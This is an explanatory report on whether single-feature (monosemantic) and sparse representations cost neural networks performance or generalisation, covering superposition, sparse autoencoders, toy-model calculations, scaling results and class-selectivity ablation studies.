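# Whether sparse, single-feature representations limit how well neural networks generalise

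## What single-feature and sparse representations are

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its answer from them. Each position in a list is a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. In a single-feature representation, every unit tracks only one recognisable property of the input. Sparsity can mean either that only a few units are active at a time or that only a few of the possible connections between units exist. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, would like both properties because a person could then understand a network one unit at a time. Ordinary training rarely produces a network that can be understood this way. People disagree about how much it harms a network to design it with these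 properties, and some think it helps.

### Features, units and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French" or "there is a dog's snout here". The field has no agreed definition more precise than that. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses properties that most people would recognise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and leans towards defining a feature as anything a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. This report uses the first, looser sense, because the *Toy Models* definition assumes that large enough networks have single-feature neurons, which is part of the dispute.

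A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). A standard example from vision is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees either neuron active learns rather little about the input.

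How strict the definition is depends on what counts as one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in language models that seemed to represent athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's activation over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, and the hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. Measurement can't settle whether hockey and Canada together count as one feature or two.

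A feature can also correspond to a direction that is not a single unit. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each unit in a layer, and the activation along it is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its weight. A unit is the special case where its own weight is one and all the others are zero. Training has some tendency to align features with units because the nonlinearity, a simple operation such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each unit separately, but this alignment is not guaranteed.

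A network can have a fairly clean single-feature direction that nobody would find by inspecting its neurons one by one. Bricken and colleagues found a direction in their small model that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. The direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers searched the top 20 examples for each neuron, they found Arabic in only one example, for one neuron.

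### Sparse activations and sparse weights

Activation sparsity means that only a few units are non-zero on any one input. It does not guarantee that each unit represents a single feature. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which exactly one neuron is active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

A toy case explains why. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its loss is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. If the neuron fires on A alone, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to spread its bets over three tokens:

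$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron does better. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic as long as it trains on cross-entropy. The example is small for such a strong conclusion, although their training runs were consistent with it. The toy network also has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, one per feature, the loss would fall to zero.

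Weight sparsity means that most connections between units have a weight of exactly zero. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million possible connections between them. If 99% of those weights are zero, a unit in the second layer receives input from ten units on average instead of a thousand, and a person can trace what goes into it. But two of those ten inputs might be a cat-face unit and a car-front unit, so a sparsely connected unit can still be polysemantic.

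### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 512 units has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, and the network can use these to represent the extra features. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also produces a little activity along the directions of other features, which is called interference. Interference is tolerable when features are rare, since overlapping features are then seldom active together, and the nonlinearity can remove small false signals. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a small network noisily simulating a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron.

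Gurnee and colleagues showed this in working language models. They searched for neurons that respond to two-word terms such as "social security" but not to either word without the other. They found many, but each also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of them still separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data, because the three neurons had few other phrases in common.

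Superposition, a hypothesis about directions, implies polysemanticity, an observation about units, because if features outnumber units, some units must respond to more than one feature. But polysemanticity can occur without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which two neurons store one feature each and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. The lone neuron that fires on A and B is also polysemantic without superposition, in its case because the network does not store A and B separately at all.

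Making a network bigger may not eliminate polysemanticity. Extra units relieve the shortage that drives superposition, but they don't make rotated features line up with individual units. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from each cause.

### Sparse autoencoders

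One can also leave the network as it is and look for its directions afterwards. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as follows, for an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

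$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, compares the remainder with $n$ learned patterns (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$), shifts each result by a learned bias and sets the negative ones to zero. That leaves $n$ numbers, the latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions, each in proportion to its latent, to get an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activations. Training minimises

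$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the latents' sizes, pushes latents towards zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. An unwelcome side effect is that the penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest:

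$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses four latents per activation dimension and $k = 64$ by default. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents for one layer of GPT-4.

An autoencoder can have few active latents and a small reconstruction error without its latents being meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation vector, and it would explain nothing. The number of latents also determines how finely the autoencoder splits features. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more.

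Training an SAE adjusts only the SAE's own weights, so the original model keeps the same weights, answers and polysemantic neurons. The model's behaviour changes only if someone feeds $\hat{x}$ back into it in place of $x$, which researchers do to see how much the SAE's description has missed. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their largest autoencoder, the loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more forgiving scale, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from deleting the activations altogether. Both numbers measure how much is lost in the SAE's reconstruction, not how much performance a network would lose by being built from single-feature units.

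### How researchers measure monosemanticity

A unit is monosemantic if it fires on one feature and nothing else. Ruling out other features is the hard part. The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate the unit most and look for a common theme.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can support a confident label in one dataset and a different one in another. BERT is a language model from 2018. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated its neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia text, they were statements that began with a date and described historical events. On novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

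The team then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set held top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and 82% of those that most activated a random direction, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Random mixtures of neurons therefore looked as meaningful as single neurons, partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so almost any direction has a cluster of similar sentences at its far end.

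Looking only at top examples also misses what a unit does at moderate strength. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled from 11 evenly spaced bands of activation, from barely active to the maximum. One of them, without knowing which items were neurons, scored 412 bands from 162 neurons and SAE features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median band from an SAE feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The weaker bands fitted the hypotheses less well. Even for the Arabic direction, only a quarter of the tokens at the lowest activation level were Arabic script.

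Human scoring is slow. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A language model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then uses only that description to predict how active the neuron will be on other passages. The score measures how closely the predictions match the neuron's actual activity. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model of its own, but acknowledged that GPT-4, which wrote them, produced worse descriptions than people did.

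Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" gets a high score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test, checking whether the neuron fires on all the inputs that fit the description, and only on those, and whether intervening on it has the effect the description implies. Even the most confident GPT-4 descriptions had high error rates and little causal effect. SAE evaluations have a similar problem. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

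Probing starts with a feature that the researcher names in advance. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect that feature from a network's frozen activations. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to at most $k$ neurons. If a probe with $k = 1$ does as well as one with $k = 256$, the feature has something close to its own neuron. They ran these probes for over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

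A poor score at $k = 1$ does not prove superposition, though, because a model may represent "living female soccer player" with three separate monosemantic neurons for living, female and soccer. Nor does a good score prove that a neuron is monosemantic. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, where F1 combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of titles it catches. Over ordinary text, however, titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were rare among the random tokens used as counterexamples. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that they believe are monosemantic, including for French text, but they think this is extremely difficult to prove because a sufficiently rare second feature may never appear in a sample.

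### What "cost" and "generalise" can mean

The claim that single-feature networks perform worse has three versions, two of which can be illustrated with invented numbers. In this example, a dense network (an ordinary one with no enforced sparsity) reaches a loss of 3.0 on some body of text, while a sparse network of the same size reaches 3.2. The first version of the claim concerns this gap of 0.2, which is the higher loss at the same size. The designers then widen the sparse network until it also reaches 3.0, which takes four times the computation. The second version concerns this extra compute needed to reach the same loss, which can be large even when the gap in loss looks small.

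When both networks have a loss of 3.0, one can make a loss-matched comparison of how well they do on inputs unlike their training data. If the wider network did worse, that would be a different kind of disadvantage, one that can't be predicted from the 0.2 or the factor of four. It might even do better.

"Generalise" also has more than one meaning. For a classifier that learns to pick out complaints among customer emails, the easiest test uses held-out data, meaning emails from the same batch that were not used in training. Validation loss measures only this. A harder test uses noisy or shifted data, such as emails full of typing errors or emails from a country the company has just entered. These inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they follow a different distribution from the training inputs.

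New combinations of known features are a special case of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Suppose the training set contains French emails and emails about refunds, but no French emails about refunds. Handling a French email about a refund correctly would be compositional generalisation. Superposition may be particularly relevant here because it works well when overlapping features rarely occur together, and a test of new combinations may pair overlapping features that never occurred together in training. Whether trained networks fail for this reason is an empirical question.

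### Four views

The view that giving each feature its own unit wastes capacity rests on the work of Elhage and colleagues. When features are many and rare, a layer that represents them this way has to leave most of them out. This is essentially a claim about loss at a fixed size. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues considered any general benefit of superposition for generalisation or robustness unestablished.

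Some researchers make the bolder claim that single-feature units harm generalisation. They have measured how selective units are and trained networks to lower the scores. For image networks they have used the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's response to the class it responds to most strongly with its response to the others. For neurons in larger models they have used the Monosemantic Scale. Other machine-learning researchers argue that single-feature representations generalise better, mainly on the basis of tests with noise and scarce data.

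Some interpretability researchers build networks with few active neurons or few non-zero weights. One early attempt was SoLU, an activation function from the AI company Anthropic. These researchers think such networks do need more width and compute, but that a designer can choose to provide them. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, started with roughly that expectation but gave it up. They had expected enforced sparsity to produce monosemantic models with a much higher loss, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

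## The case that one feature per unit wastes capacity

The case against single-feature units is that, when features are rare, a layer of fixed width usually has a lower loss if it stores them in superposition than if it gives some their own dimensions and ignores the rest. Elhage and colleagues made this case by training very small networks on artificial data. They chose the features themselves, so they could see exactly which ones each network kept.

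### The toy model

The network receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature's column of $W$ gives its direction in the hidden layer. The network represents the feature if the column's length is close to one and does not if it is close to zero. The transpose of $W$ reconstructs the features from the hidden layer. The bias $b$ lets the network output an average value for a feature it does not represent, and a negative bias removes small false signals.

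Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much an error on that feature adds to the loss:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment the network had 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A version without the final ReLU always represented the five most important features and ignored the other 15. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present. As the researchers made the features rarer, it represented more than five, and the less important features were the first to overlap. At first, pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. When the features were rarer still, the network arranged them in more complicated shapes.

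Representing one more feature reduces the error on that feature but creates interference with others. Without a ReLU, the interference always outweighs the benefit once the dimensions are full. To see what the ReLU changes, one can sort the inputs by how many features are active:

$$L = (1-S)^n L_n + \dots + (1-S)S^{n-1}L_1 + S^n L_0$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss from inputs with exactly $k$ active features. When features are very rare, the last two terms dominate. If only one feature is active, its interference with other features affects outputs that should be zero. The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, and a negative bias can do the same for small positive interference. Sharing units therefore adds little to the loss, because most of the remaining errors occur on combinations of features that rarely appear in the input.

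Elhage and colleagues studied a network with two features and one hidden dimension, varying how rare both features were and how important the second was. The network either gave the dimension to one feature or stored the two in opposite directions, and it switched abruptly between these outcomes as the settings changed. Shi and colleagues caution that these results show the codes that training reached, which may not be the best available. They also cite a calculation by Tom McGrath, who found that when both features are common and important, the network instead gives them the same direction and can't tell them apart.

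This toy model's hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so one could rotate it without changing any output, and it makes no sense to ask whether its units are monosemantic. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, the neurons were monosemantic when features were common and became polysemantic as features grew rarer. At intermediate frequencies, some networks had both kinds of neuron.

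They also trained a network to return the absolute value of each feature. The obvious method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would serve 20 features. When the features were rare enough, a network with 40 neurons represented more than 40 features and still calculated useful approximations of their absolute values. Sharing neurons between features can therefore help with computation as well as storage.

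These experiments don't measure how much the network gains from superposition. Making features rarer changes the task, so Elhage and colleagues could not compare the losses of networks with more and less superposition. For two features, we can calculate the gain by hand.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each present with probability $p$. Each feature has a random value between 0 and 1 when present and is zero when absent. The network has one hidden dimension, which can hold a negative number.

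A dedicated code stores $x_1$ exactly and guesses a constant for $x_2$. The best constant is the average, $p/2$, and the expected squared error is then the variance of $x_2$:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

A shared code stores the difference $h = x_1 - x_2$. It reads $x_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1$ is 0.6 and $x_2$ is absent, the readings are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If $x_2$ is 0.4 instead, $h$ is 0.2 and the readings are 0.2 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.4. Whenever both features are present, each reading is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6. There are two errors of this size, and they occur with probability $p^2$, so the expected error is

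$$p^2\left(\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}\right) = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7.

| Probability of each feature | Error of the dedicated code | Error of the shared code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.0567 | 0.0133 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.2133 |

At $p = 0.05$, the shared code's error is about a nineteenth of the dedicated code's. The comparison slightly favours the dedicated code, because that code uses the best possible guess and the shared code's readout is untuned.

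The exact threshold depends on the assumptions. Shi and colleagues consider a case in which a feature always has the value 1 when present. If the dedicated code outputs zero for the feature it leaves out, sharing is better below $p = 1/2$. If it outputs the best constant instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. They also show that the nonlinear readout is essential, because the best linear readout of the shared code leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

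When both features are present, the dedicated code has a slightly lower average error than the shared code (about 0.309 compared with 0.333 at $p = 0.05$). It gets $x_1$ exactly right and misses $x_2$, while the shared code introduces error in both.

A second dimension would remove the error for every value of $p$ and every combination. So the argument shows only that single-feature dimensions are wasteful at a fixed width, not that they are worse when a designer can add more dimensions.

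Elhage and colleagues expect a network with superposition to perform as well as a monosemantic network with several times as many neurons, but they regard computation as the real constraint. If a network used computation only for its active neurons, a designer could split a polysemantic neuron into one neuron per feature with almost no extra computation, since usually only one of them would be active. They doubt that superposition would be optimal in such a network.

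They also argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss, even at fixed width. Training settles on the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, and small changes near a minimum have little effect. In their toy models, however, a penalty on hidden activations that removed superposition completely also raised the loss.

### How large the gain can be

With many features, the advantage of sharing can be much larger than in the two-feature case. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on this advantage in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, using a variant of the toy model. All features are equally important, their values can be positive or negative, and the readout raises each number to an odd power $q$ instead of applying a ReLU. Like the ReLU, this suppresses interference, since cubing leaves 1 unchanged but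 turns 0.1 into 0.001.

They measured how far the best weights bring the loss below that of a network that always outputs zero. If each feature has its own dimension, the reduction is of order $pm$, where $m$ is again the hidden width. Each of the $m$ dimensions serves one feature, and that feature is present a fraction $p$ of the time. If features can overlap and there are more than $m^q$ of them, the best reduction is at least of order

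$$\min\big(p\,m^{q},\; m\,p^{1/q}\big)$$

and at most of order

$$\min\big(p\,m^{q},\; m\big)$$

where the limit of $m$ requires an extra condition on the distribution of feature values. For very rare features, with $p$ below $m^{-q}$, the two bounds agree, and sharing beats separate dimensions by a factor of order $m^{q-1}$. With ten dimensions and a cubic readout, that is a factor of 100 for features that occur less than once in a thousand inputs, up to constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. For more common features, the advantage is at most of order $1/p$, so it shrinks as $p$ rises.

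These bounds concern the best possible weights. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use finite-field theory to construct weights that achieve the gain, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to find anything so structured. In their numerical runs with 10 and 15 dimensions and 6,000 features, the gain followed the predicted trend when features were very rare. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, so it supports the general argument but does not show how much a language model gains.

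### Loss and width in language models

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed superposition as part of the explanation. They used a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others, and controlled superposition through weight decay, a term in training that normally shrinks the weights. Strong weight decay leaves most features without a direction, while negative weight decay pushes every feature's direction towards length one. This method keeps the data and the task the same, so the losses are comparable, which they were not in the earlier experiments. At equal width, networks with more superposition had lower losses.

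Liu and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In weak superposition, the network represents the most frequent features with little interference and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. If the network represents the top $m$ features and there are many more, the loss falls approximately as

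$$L \propto \frac{1}{m^{\alpha-1}}$$

In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and its errors come from overlaps between the features' vectors. When there are far more vectors of length one than dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared overlap of about $1/m$ or more, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. In the trained networks, the vectors of the most frequent features came close to this limit on average. The loss depends on squared overlaps, so it falls as $1/m$. This scaling holds across a wide range of frequency distributions, although the loss falls faster if a few features are much more common than the rest.

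The two formulas imply that, for $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the loss takes four times the width in weak superposition but only twice the width in strong superposition. For $\alpha = 1.2$, it takes 32 times the width in weak superposition and still only twice in strong superposition. Liu and colleagues found that $\alpha$ is close to 1 for tokens in text, which is where the advantage of sharing should be greatest.

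They then compared the prediction with four families of open-weight language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. For the loss they fitted

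$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on size, including the unpredictability of the text itself. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. From published results on Chinchilla, another family of language models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

An exponent close to 1 is not enough to identify its cause, though. Liu and colleagues cite other theories that also predict $1/m$. In one, many parameters do the same task with independent noise, which averages out as the network widens. They argue that this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than the task needs. Shi and colleagues still think the mechanism behind the language-model results has not been established.

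The measured overlaps don't settle the question either, because random directions in $m$ dimensions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Some of a language model's loss also comes from the processing in its layers, which the toy model leaves out, and Liu and colleagues assume that this part shrinks at a similar rate. A more direct test would vary the amount of superposition in language models of the same width and measure the loss, but they did this only in the toy model.

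Even if superposition explains the exponent, the finding is about directions rather than neurons. The width $m$ is the length of the list of activations that passes from one layer of a language model to the next. As in the first toy model, the coordinates of this list have no special status. Neurons are inside the layers, and their activations form a separate list that is usually longer. A network could therefore store features along overlapping directions between layers and still have single-feature neurons within each layer.

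### Single-feature neurons at no extra loss

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) uses a toy network whose input is a list of 64 numbers containing a random mixture of 512 features, so the features are already in superposition in the input. Each feature is present one time in 64, which means eight are active on average. The input passes through a layer of ReLU neurons and then a linear output layer. The number of neurons can be set freely without changing the input or output.

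The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the network has to recover all 512 feature values from a mixture of them. In the second, it has to turn one random mixture of the features into a different one. In the third, it receives a mixture of the differences between two sets of features and has to return the absolute value of each difference. A neuron counted as monosemantic if, when the features were presented one at a time, a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses.

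On the first task, networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. That number depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate in this experiment, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

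A network can have two neurons for every feature and still become polysemantic, even though this doesn't lower its loss. According to Shi and colleagues, this can happen when the random starting weights assign several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity then keeps them there. Polysemantic neurons in an ordinary network are therefore not evidence that polysemanticity helps it.

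Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron from firing until its input passes a threshold, which filters out weak signals that are probably interference. They therefore tried to steer training by starting the biases at around −1 instead of 0. No neuron fires at that setting and the network can't learn, so they applied a small weight decay to the biases, which moved them slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final solution.

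On the first task, this produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. Each network still had 65 polysemantic neurons, which together made a small linear correction to the outputs. Penalising activations directly gave similar results at best, and too strong a penalty raised the loss.

The second task gave similar results. On the third, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but producing them reliably required negative starting biases plus either a high learning rate or a slower decay.

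The method depends on features being rare. On the first task, monosemantic neurons began to disappear when about 16 of the 512 features were active at once, and almost none remained at about 128. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, neurons instead became polysemantic as features grew rarer, because there were too few neurons and rarity made sharing them less harmful. Jermyn and colleagues supplied enough neurons, and rarity made each feature easier to separate from the interference in the input.

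The effect of the negative starting biases on the loss depended on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, there was no visible effect. With 256, 384 or 512, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512, the number of features, they did slightly better. The researchers tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons compensate for having too few neurons for the task. On this evidence, single-feature neurons do worsen performance at some fixed widths, but the effect was small and disappeared once neurons outnumbered features.

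In the first task, each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the number of neurons doubles both the weights and the computation. Beyond 512 neurons, the loss barely improved, and the additional computation mainly produced more monosemantic neurons.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by removing connections. Even modest weight sparsity raised the loss so much that dense networks did better with the same amount of computation. Their method was crude, with connections chosen at random and kept fixed during training, so the result is weak evidence about methods that learn which connections to keep.

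The toy task also had only 512 features, and nobody knows how many a language model would need. Elhage and colleagues expect a great many, because language models contain information about people, including some of the researchers, who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. Giving every such feature its own neuron could greatly increase computation if each neuron has to be computed on every input.

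### What toy models can show about generalisation

All these experiments measure performance as loss on inputs from the training distribution. Jermyn and colleagues generated new random examples at every step, so the expected training and test losses were the same, and memorising particular examples would not have helped. The results therefore concern how well a network of a given size can fit a distribution. They don't show whether single-feature units would help or hurt a network trained on limited data.

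In the two-feature example, the shared code fails when both features are present, but it can still have a lower average error than the dedicated code when the features become more common. If both codes are set up for $p = 0.05$ and then stay fixed, and the features remain independent, the shared code has the lower average error until $p$ reaches about 0.93. This is because the dedicated code continues to guess 0.025 for the feature it leaves out, and that guess gets worse as $p$ rises. A network with two dimensions would be unaffected by the rise in $p$.

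Elhage and colleagues tested toy networks on one kind of unusual input, in which small changes are designed to cause as much error as possible. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes. The researchers were hesitant to say how far superposition explains similar weaknesses in real networks, for which there are other plausible explanations.

In toy models, researchers also choose the features in advance. In most of these experiments, the features are independent and the network's task is to reproduce them. A real classifier has to discover which properties of its inputs are useful, and it may rely on one that happens to work only in the training data. Giving that property its own unit would not make it more reliable on new inputs.

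Equal loss also does not guarantee equal ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to further training. They did not test this, and they could not have tested reasoning in their toy network, which only reconstructs its input.

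## The case that single-feature units harm generalisation

Some researchers argue that selective units hurt performance on new data, and not only because they use up capacity. The claim began in 2018 with experiments on image classifiers. In 2024, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied a version of it to monosemantic neurons, and another group disputed it.

### Removing units from trained networks

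A large network can memorise its training set even when the labels are random. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked how a network that memorises differs from one that has learned a real pattern. They reasoned that a memorising network has to use more of its capacity, so disturbing a randomly chosen part of it is more likely to harm its performance.

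To force networks to memorise, the team shuffled a fraction of the labels in the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. The largest network had 50 layers, a standard size at the time. After training, the team ablated units by fixing their activations at zero. In the convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, they treated all the activations of one filter as a single unit. They ablated more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training data. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on the true labels, and were also more sensitive to random noise in their activations.

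The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. The team trained 200 networks with the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In a separate test of 96 combinations of training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

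These results concern how much a network relies on individual units, whatever the units respond to. A network could rely heavily on polysemantic units. To find out whether selective units matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues used the class selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most strongly, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

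Removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers.

The evidence that selectivity might be harmful came from comparing networks with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. On CIFAR-10, networks with batch normalisation withstood ablation better and had less selective units. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, but called for further work. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

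Batch normalisation changes much else about a network, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablating one unit does little damage if other units carry the same information, even when that information is essential. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because training has already shaped the rest of the network around them.

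Other ablation studies had reached conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos cite Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), who confirmed the findings for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed many units together. Another team found that removing a class-selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often hid the loss in the overall score.

### Training networks to be less selective

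Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, changed selectivity directly during training. They added a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index, taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. The output layer was exempt because it has to be class-selective.

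They trained three types of convolutional network, all small even for 2020, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
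| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 20-fold | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | reduced 5-fold | fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | reduced 10-fold | fell by about 1 point |

Only ResNet18 improved. Its accuracy peaked at $\alpha = -1$, then declined, and was below the starting level once mean selectivity dropped under about 0.10. The results for the other two networks show only that class-selective units are largely unnecessary, not that they are harmful.

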